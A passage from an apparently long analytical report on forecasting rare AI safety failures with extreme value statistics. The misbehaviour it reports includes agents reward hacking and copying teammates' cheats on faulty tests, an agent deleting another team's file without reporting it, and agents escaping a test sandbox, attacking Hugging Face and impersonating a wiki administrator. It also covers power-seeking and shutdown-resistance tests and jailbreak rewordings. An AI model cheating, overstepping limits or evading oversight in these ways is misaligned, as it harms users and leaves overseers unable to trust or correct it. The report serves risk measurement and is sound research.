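An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimates are usually the worse mistake. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that lets the analyst choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates.

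Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

The experiments were also very different from real use. The inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens, and each "failure" was a single token that a developer could easily filter out.

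### A line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme value methods to realistic queries. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single response shows only whether the model failed that time, but the elicitation probability shows how likely it was to fail, so a test can be informative even when nothing goes wrong.

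They define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In flood terms, Q(n) is a return level and n is its return period in queries. To estimate it for an n larger than the test, they first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

This spreads out very small probabilities, which would otherwise bunch together near zero. They then assume that the scores have an exponential upper tail, which is the generalized Pareto distribution with a shape of zero. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm falls in a straight line:

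ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a, and convert that score back into a probability. Extreme value theory also allows shapes other than zero, and they justify choosing zero partly by analogy with how regularly a language model's prediction error falls as training grows.

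The table shows a hypothetical model. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the rest extend the line.

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | −0.14 | 32% |

The score rises by 0.69 with every tenfold increase in rarity. If this linear relationship is right, a tester who samples one response to each of the 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. But in a deployment of 100,000 queries, the most dangerous query would typically cause a failure about one time in ten.

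This model's return period depends on what counts as the event. A query that causes a failure more than half the time appears about once in 5.4 million queries. An actual failure happens about once in 175,000 queries, because queries with lower elicitation probabilities are much more common and their risks add up. Jones and colleagues forecast both risks, as well as the highest elicitation probability in a deployment.

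### How accurate the forecasts were

Their main experiment, on misuse, used queries that sought dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence per topic instead of any harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made forecasts with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

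Across all these sizes, the straight-line forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. The log-normal forecasts missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%.

The method's forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three on average. Larger tests reduced the average error from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

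The straight line underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the straight line tends to err on the side of caution.

Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. In this test they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and generated about 100,000 of them. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

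| What they forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: fraction of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: fraction of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

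The very small errors in the fourth row are for all questions. The errors were larger (0.19 and 0.28) when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring real failures, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of dangerous information. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the change 75% of the time.

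### Where the straight line fails

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten scores depends on which queries happen to be in the test. For an exponential tail, a slope estimated from ten points has a standard error of at least 1/√10, or 32%. In the hypothetical example, an error of that size could change the estimated elicitation probability of the one-in-100,000 query from 10% to anywhere between 3% and 23%. The researchers also did not test a deployment more than a thousand times as large as the evaluation, because finding the true answer would have taken too much computation.

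Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identified two sources of forecast error. The first is random error, which would remain even if the tail were exactly exponential. With ten points, it makes forecasts too high on average, which may help explain why only 34% of the misuse forecasts were underestimates. The second is curvature in the tail, which makes forecasts too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier.

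The most dangerous error happens when the test lacks a rare kind of query that deployment contains. In one artificial test case, such a kind made up 0.32% of queries. A test of 44 queries then has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary queries. A more flexible curve, such as a generalized Pareto distribution with an adjustable shape, doesn't help, because the test has no data on the rare kind.

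Another test used the method to forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, using real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size.

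This was a harsh test because the forecasts used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the data and some came from fairly ordinary prompts. But using more prompts doesn't guarantee a better forecast. On a similar measure for one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. An analyst therefore can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

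Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained a small model further so that its highest scores would follow a straight line. This reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model's behaviour on them.

### The same question, asked 10,000 times

Measuring the chance of any harmful answer takes so many samples that Jones and colleagues used the probability of one sentence in most of their experiments. Angell and colleagues studied how to measure that chance with fewer samples. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. For the first column of results, they had each model always pick its most likely next token. For the second, they sampled 10,000 responses per request.

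| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one try but not after 10,000 tries. All five models are small and don't reason at length before answering, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's leading models.

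To avoid taking 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, as Wu and Hilton had done, but applied it to responses instead of inputs. They sampled from a version of the model that fails more often and weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would have a 95% chance of containing no failure.

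The smallest estimates are hard to check because the comparison used only 10,000 responses. With that sample, a measured rate of 1 in 1,000 is based on only ten failures and has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and relies on another AI model to judge which responses are harmful. The judge's errors matter more as failures become rarer. If the true rate is one per million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, about 99% of the flagged responses will be false alarms.

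### Test queries that resemble real ones

A return period also depends on how users word their queries. Angell and colleagues reworded each of 309 requests in 25 ordinary ways and found that the wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording, so the return period fell from 200 billion queries to about 670.

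Nobody could verify the first of those figures by direct sampling, but a simpler check supports the pattern. With 100 responses per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the worst rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 11% and 61%. A return period for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will fail in deployment, and an analyst needs a sample of the wordings that people use.

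Angell and colleagues then tested whether results from some queries predict the risk from others. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% as the test and 70% as the deployment. If F is the fraction of test queries with an elicitation probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

1 − F^n

This is the flood formula from the start of the report, with F in place of 1 − 1/T. The predictions were close to the actual results, but this was an easier check than the one Jones and colleagues ran. The deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test, and the random split put rewordings of almost every request in both. The calculation also used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so it assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one in the test.

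Developers can get more realistic queries from past use. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made this way with what happened after release for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

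The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. This means the predicted return period was 59,000 responses and the actual one was about 2,800. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave, rather than differences between old and new conversations. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tests of models that use tools therefore need to simulate the tools realistically, as well as the queries.

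To estimate failures rarer than 1 in 200,000, a developer could calculate elicitation probabilities for these replayed conversations and extrapolate from the highest ones. The forecast would still be too low if the sample missed a rare and dangerous kind of conversation.

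## Safeguard failures when models, users and defences change

Forecasts for one fixed model assume conditions that developers can create in a test but that rarely last in real use. After release, developers replace the model, users learn from one another, and agents read each other's work. The return period, measured in queries, can therefore change from month to month, and even a correct average is a poor guide to the worst days.

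### Each release has its own failure rate

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much current models differ. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often an agent reward hacks, meaning that it cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

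| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 24 runs |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 13 runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 7 runs |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 runs |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2 runs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.6 runs |

Cheating rates can change a lot within one family of models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, less than a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5. A company that upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have a long record of failures that no longer applied and little data on the new model. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its return period could be from 13 to 83 runs.

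An analyst can extend a capability trend line to the next release, but that doesn't seem to work for cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. But a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, according to CyberScoop, and the researchers suspect that training techniques are responsible. If so, a future model's ECI score would not help to predict how often it will cheat.

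A low rate of one kind of failure also doesn't imply a low rate of another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack an agent. Analysts therefore need a separate return period for each kind of failure and each release.

### Users adapt and developers respond

Safeguard failures differ from floods because some users deliberately look for weak points. When one user finds a way past a safeguard, others can copy the method, and the failure rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. The rate falls after the developer patches the defence, until someone finds another way past it.

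Suppose a model receives a million queries a day and normally fails on one in a million. Once a year, a method for bypassing its safeguards spreads, and for three days the model fails on one query in 10,000. The normal days produce 362 failures a year and the three bad days produce 300. The average over the year is 1.8 failures a day, compared with 1 on a normal day and 100 on a bad day. A developer who tested the model only on queries from an ordinary week would have no data on the three days that produce almost half the year's failures.

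Patching also makes old tests less informative. If a developer fixes the weaknesses a test covers, the score can improve much more than the model's resistance to new attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and collects new attacks through public contests. Even so, a contest only measures the risk from the people who entered, at the time they entered.

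### When one failure leads to another

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

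When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

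Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. The 94% figure comes from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary use.

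A cheating rate measured on single agents can be far too low for a team. Suppose each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round. On average 1.1 of them will cheat, and the chance that at least one does is 69%. If the system accepts a cheat and all the agents see it, about 15 of the 16 will cheat in the next round.

### Clusters and bad days

Statisticians measure this kind of bunching with the extremal index, θ. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) describes it as one divided by the average number of threshold exceedances in a cluster. If failures come in clusters of five on average, θ is 0.2, and 100 failures form about 20 clusters. After any failure, the chance that another follows in the same cluster is 1 − θ.

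*Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) traces the formal definition to the statistician Ross Leadbetter. Take n observations and a threshold so high that, on average, τ of them exceed it. As n grows, the chance that none of them does approaches

e^(−θτ)

θ is 1 for independent observations and for some dependent ones. For the river whose great floods always come in pairs, θ is 0.5, and the formula correctly gives about a 40% chance of a great flood in a given century.

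When failures cluster, a given period is less likely to have any failures but more likely to have many. The table covers a service that averages one failure a day, assuming that all clusters are the same size and each falls within one day. A bad day is one with at least ten failures.

| Failures per cluster | θ | Chance of any failure in a day | Chance of a bad day | Return period of a bad day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
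| 1 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 9 million | 25,000 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 39% | 1 in 5,800 | 16 years |
| 5 | 0.2 | 18% | 1.8% | 57 days |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 11 days |

All four rows have the same average failure rate. A developer that measured only that rate and staffed its response team for independent failures could be overwhelmed within two weeks.

Gray Swan's figures for one of its contests suggest that successful attacks can be strongly clustered. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 26% of participants succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each, though many of the others may have made only a few attempts. Treating each person's successes as one cluster gives a θ of less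 than 0.01. Safeguard failures probably cluster less among ordinary users, who have less reason than contestants to repeat a successful attack.

*Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) explains that the extremal index is the natural measure of clustering for stationary sequences. This limits its use for AI, where the odds of failure may change. The three bad days in the earlier example could be a cluster in an unchanging process or the result of a temporary change in the odds, and failure counts alone can't settle which. Hydrologists have the same dispute over long memory and trends. A developer is better placed than a hydrologist to resolve it, because it may be able to find the cause of each failure in its logs.

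### Many copies of one model

Failures can also coincide when the agents never communicate. Thousands of companies may use the same model, and every copy has the same parameters, so a query that gets past one copy's safeguards can get past the others'. The copies won't all fail at once, because a model's output is partly random. But if a query has a 1% chance of causing a failure and someone sends it to 1,000 copies, about ten will fail.

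Suppose 1,000 companies use one model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one in a typical year, and the chance of 50 or more is practically zero. Now suppose that a tenth of each company's risk comes from a flaw they all share. The average is still ten failures a year, but each year there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 companies have one. If each failure costs $1 million, an insurer covering all the companies would pay an average of $10 million a year, but at least $1 billion in a year when the shared flaw causes failures.

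Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It makes return periods for single companies misleading, because each company would correctly report a 100-year event, and none of their records would show the shared flaw. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since one patch can repair every copy.

### What a count of incidents measures

Estimates from real incidents can also mislead, because the number of known incidents depends on how many failures happen, what share of them someone notices, and what share of those become public. If 100 failures happen every month and the share of them that becomes public rises from 2% to 10%, the count rises from 2 to 10 a month while the failure rate stays the same.

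By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic between 30 July and 9 September, in which its models broke into real systems during tests. A chart of these cases by date of disclosure would show a surge in the summer and autumn, although most of OpenAI's happened earlier. If the chart used dates of occurrence instead, recent months would look quiet, partly because companies hadn't yet disclosed everything.

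The public may not learn of an incident until months after it begins. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On 26 May they began posing as one of the wiki's administrators, but the public learned of the incident only around the start of September. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it many months earlier.

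Published incident lists also differ greatly in length. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and METR adds more as it finds them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607, collected from public posts and labelled by an AI classifier. These are unverified user reports, and 41% involved no real damage. Neither list is wrong, but return periods calculated from them would differ by a factor of about 80.

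Even with complete reporting, an analyst would have to decide what counts as one incident. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. An analyst could count this as one incident or 1,200, and the choice determines whether they are estimating the rate of clusters or of individual failures.

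The count also has to be divided by the number of queries or agent runs, because growing use can raise it even while each run becomes safer.

### A precedent from nuclear power

The nuclear industry has had many of the same problems for much longer. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) counts accidents and incidents that cost at least $20 million in 2013 dollars. The rate of these events per reactor has fallen since the 1970s. It dropped sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one event a year worldwide.

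After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost of a nuclear event fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the distribution of costs developed a very heavy tail. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the 173 other events combined, so preventing all 173 would have reduced the total cost by only about a sixth.

Wheatley and colleagues describe the tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than x is

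(x/u)^(−α)

where u is the $20 million threshold and α is between 0.5 and 0.6. In the terms used for floods, this is a generalized Pareto tail with a shape parameter of 1/α, or about 1.8. The mean of such a distribution is infinite. The table shows a simplified version of the calculation for an event as costly as Fukushima, at $166 billion, with 388 reactors and 0.003 events per reactor per year.

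| α | Chance that an event is this costly | Average wait | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 78 years | 54 years |
| 0.55 | 0.7% | 123 years | 85 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4% | 193 years | 134 years |

*Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016) estimates, from a range of models, a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, and of one like Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years. The paper defines a "return period" as the time until the chance reaches 50%, which is shorter than the average wait. The Fukushima estimate implies a probability of about 2% to 6% over five years. The paper puts the standard error of its estimates at about 50%.

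They also suspect that the worst accidents, which they call "dragon kings", come from a different distribution than the others. In Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), an earlier version of the study, the four largest radiation releases are well above the curve that fits the smaller ones. Those releases may have been so large because the accidents escalated once control was lost. The test gives a p-value of 0.04 from only 15 releases, so the evidence is suggestive.

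Some nuclear experts reject this approach. They argue that every reactor is different and that the industry changes its designs and procedures after each accident, so no fixed process produces the record. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty and still find stable patterns. They also tested whether the distribution of costs had changed over time, and found that it differed significantly before and after 1980 but not between the 1980s and 1990 to 2014.

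Defenders of the nuclear industry's method, which adds up the probabilities of specific chains of failures, say its estimates look too low because people ignore their limited scope. Many cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. A later estimate, based on near misses at Western reactors, is close to the industry's figures for damage to the reactor core. It covers a narrower type of event and fewer plants than the worldwide cost estimate, so both can be right.

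The data are open to criticism too. In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) made a separate estimate that also pointed to more severe accidents than people expected. They had to use lists from a newspaper and from Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published none. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, a later collection, uses a broader definition and has 1,250 events. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates describe mostly older reactors and leave out improvements made in response to Fukushima. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) calculate that new designs could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one in 300 years of worldwide operation.

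Two of the study's methods would suit AI incidents. Wheatley and colleagues counted events with a shared cause as one, so the several meltdowns at Fukushima count once. They also measured severity in dollars, because the IAEA's scale stops at level 7 and Fukushima would need a score between 10 and 11 to match its cost. A list of AI incidents whose top grade is "severe" has the same flaw, because a severe failure and one a thousand times worse would get the same grade.

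### When developers fix what they find

Engineers use reliability-growth models for systems that improve as people find and repair faults. In a common version, the expected number of failures after t units of testing is

N(t) = a × t^b

Here a sets the scale. If b is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if b is less than 1, the rate is falling. The current rate is b × N(t)/t, so when b is less than 1, it is lower than the average rate so far, N(t)/t.

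Suppose testers find 10 failures in the first million queries and 32 in the first ten million, and the developer fixes each one as it is found. Then b is about 0.5. The average over the whole test is 3.2 failures per million queries, but the current rate is only 1.6. To halve the current rate, the testers would need to reach 40 million queries in total.

These models assume that later testing resembles earlier testing and that repairs will keep working as they have so far. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Users change their methods in response to a patch, and further training to remove one fault alters parameters that affect other behaviour, so it can create new faults or bring back old ones. A replacement AI model may need a new curve. The statistical models also count failures without regard to severity, and in the nuclear record failures became less frequent while the tail of their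 cost distribution became heavier.

### What zero failures can establish

The 95% upper limit of about 3/n, for a test of n queries without a failure, comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower.

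The rule of three applies only to independent trials of a process that doesn't change. If a developer tests a new model on 10,000 queries each month for a year and finds no failures, the upper bound on the latest model's failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The bound would be 3 in 120,000 only if all twelve models had the same failure rate.

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's 84 cases, which puts the upper bound on its cheating rate at 3.5% if the trials are independent. But most of Vaid's experiments used 14 problems six times each. If this one did too, and the model always behaves the same way on the same problem, there were really only 14 trials and the bound is 19%. Both bounds apply only to problems of that kind. On Gray Swan's more varied tasks, the same model cheated in 4.1% of runs.

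## Jumps with no precedent, and what to use for them

The jump that matters most may come from a mechanism that has never operated before, such as AI that redesigns itself without human help. A tail fitted to past gains describes only the processes that produced them, so even a close fit gives no information about a new process. Similarly, a test can't reveal a kind of failure that none of its queries provoke.

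The AI data cover too short a period to rule out a jump from a new mechanism. The fifteen record gains on the ECI since o1-mini span 2.2 years. Even if none of them came from a new mechanism, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the arrival rate of such mechanisms at 3/2.2, or about 1.4 a year. The data would then be compatible with a new mechanism every nine months on average, or with no new mechanisms at all.

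An analyst can add the risk that the fit leaves out. The earlier estimate of the chance of a 10-point gain between 2027 and 2029 was 31%, assuming a constant rate and an exponential tail. If there is also an independent 10% chance that a new mechanism produces such a gain, the total is 1 − 0.69 × 0.90, or 38%. The analyst has to get the 10% from somewhere other than the fit.

### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

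*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, online by March 2018) collects eleven arguments for a jump in capability around the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The table lists eight.

| Argument | Why it suggests a jump | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Humans achieve far more than other apes, although little evolutionary time separates them | Evolution wasn't selecting for what humans excel at, and their success may come from sharing ideas |
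| One algorithm | Intelligence may depend on one simple insight that brings most of the gain at once | People have discovered many simple things, and few caused jumps |
| Intelligence explosion | AI that improves AI makes each step faster than the last | Feedback loops are common but rarely go fast and far enough to dominate |
| Many copies | Once one system exists, its developer can run huge numbers of it | Each copy replaces software that was only slightly worse |
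| Uneven skills | A machine that matches people at every part of a job will far exceed them at some parts | People can use the machine for those parts before it can do the whole job |
| Starting high | The first AGI may bring a new ability that is already strong | An important new ability would also show up as a jump in some older, broader measure |
| Payoff thresholds | Steady progress can cross a line that matters, as when a boat can first reach the next island | Developers spend more to reach valuable thresholds, which offsets much of the gain |
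| Competition with humans | Going from slightly worse than people to slightly better could greatly raise the value of AI | People vary widely in skill, and the machine's advantage varies by task |

AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing enough to raise its estimate above the low base rate for all technologies, but it considers the question open.

Several of the replies share the premise that jumps would be common if a given cause often produced them, and jumps are not common. This argument works well against causes that many technologies share, such as cheap copying. It is weaker against the intelligence explosion, because few earlier technologies did much of the research needed to improve them. Coding agents now do some AI research, so the feedback loop exists, though its strength is uncertain.

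An intelligence explosion might also not produce a jump in the sense used here. As AI Impacts points out, each step would be only a little faster than the last. The trend line would keep getting steeper, possibly without any single release far above it.

### Do heavily worked-on metrics jump?

People who expect continuity argue that a metric rarely jumps if many people are already working hard to improve it, because someone has usually taken part of any large gain available at a reasonable cost. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to build one, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money.

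Chess supports this view, since programmers competed for decades and their best programs' ratings had no ten-year jump. The first reasoning models also support it, because they used a new mechanism to raise a metric that several companies were working hard to improve, yet put the ECI record only about a year ahead of the trend.

Superconductors are a counterexample, because physicists had tried for decades to improve them before the 140-year jump of 1987. Nuclear weapons are less clear evidence for either side. They were a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts notes that they were not obviously one in cost-effectiveness. The economic argument may therefore hold for cost-effectiveness, but people planning for an attack care about explosive power.

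Heavy investment in AI is a reason to expect fairly smooth progress on broad measures such as the ECI. It is less reason to expect no sudden jump in a narrow, dangerous ability that nobody is trying to improve or measure, or a jump caused by a new mechanism comparable to nuclear fission.

### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette, a co-author of the nuclear accident study, had already looked for "dragon kings" in other fields. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he describes them as events far larger than the distribution of smaller ones would suggest, because some mechanism amplified them. Paris is several times as large as one would predict from the sizes of other French cities, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralised government. When a material breaks, the final rupture releases many times more energy than any of the small cracks before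 it.

Stock-market crashes show how an analyst can miss the amplifying mechanism. Sornette estimates that the Nasdaq share index falls 10% in one day about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, the chance of three such falls in a row would be one in a billion, a return period of 4 million years. Yet many crashes of that size have happened around the world in recent decades. Large losses become linked for a few days during a crash, so odds calculated from ordinary days no longer apply.

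Stronger connections between the parts of a system can create dragon kings. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes a simulation of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a surface. Usually a few blocks slip at a time, and large slips are rarer than small ones. With stiff enough springs, all the blocks sometimes slip together, much more often than the frequency of smaller slips would suggest. A record made with weak springs would not show this, just as Vaid's tests of single agents did not show how cheating spreads in teams.

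It is hard to tell a dragon king from the largest event of an ordinary process. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) reports that researchers still disagree about whether any earthquakes qualify. Sornette and Ouillon cite a clearer case, physics papers with more than 1,500 citations, but it comes from a study of 418,438 papers. Fifteen AI record gains are far too few to show whether Claude Fable 5.2 is a dragon king.

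### Taleb and small samples

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former trader, popularised the term "black swan" for a rare, high-impact event that people fail to foresee. Sornette thinks some of these events, which he calls dragon kings, are predictable because the mechanism behind them may produce signs as it builds up. Sornette and Ouillon point to a warning about an oil-price bubble, published in June 2008, the month before prices began to collapse, but one success is weak evidence without knowing how many other warnings were false alarms.

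Taleb's warnings about small samples apply even if no new mechanism appears. People tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event they know of, which Taleb calls the Lucretius problem (explained in *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). If conditions don't change, the worst flood in two centuries is equally likely to fall in either one. A town that prepares only for the worst flood of the past century therefore has a 50% chance of a larger one in the next.

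Small samples can also miss much of the average loss when the tail is heavy. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. The largest of 100 losses is typically near the level that one loss in 100 exceeds. Losses above that level make up 46% of the long-run average, compared with 6% if the tail is exponential. An insurer that based its premiums on 100 past losses, all below that level, would charge only about half of what it needs. With 10,000 losses, those above the corresponding level would still make up about 22% of the average. Fitting a tail is meant to estimate the missing part, but the result depends on the shape parameter, which is poorly known.

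### Modelling a threshold

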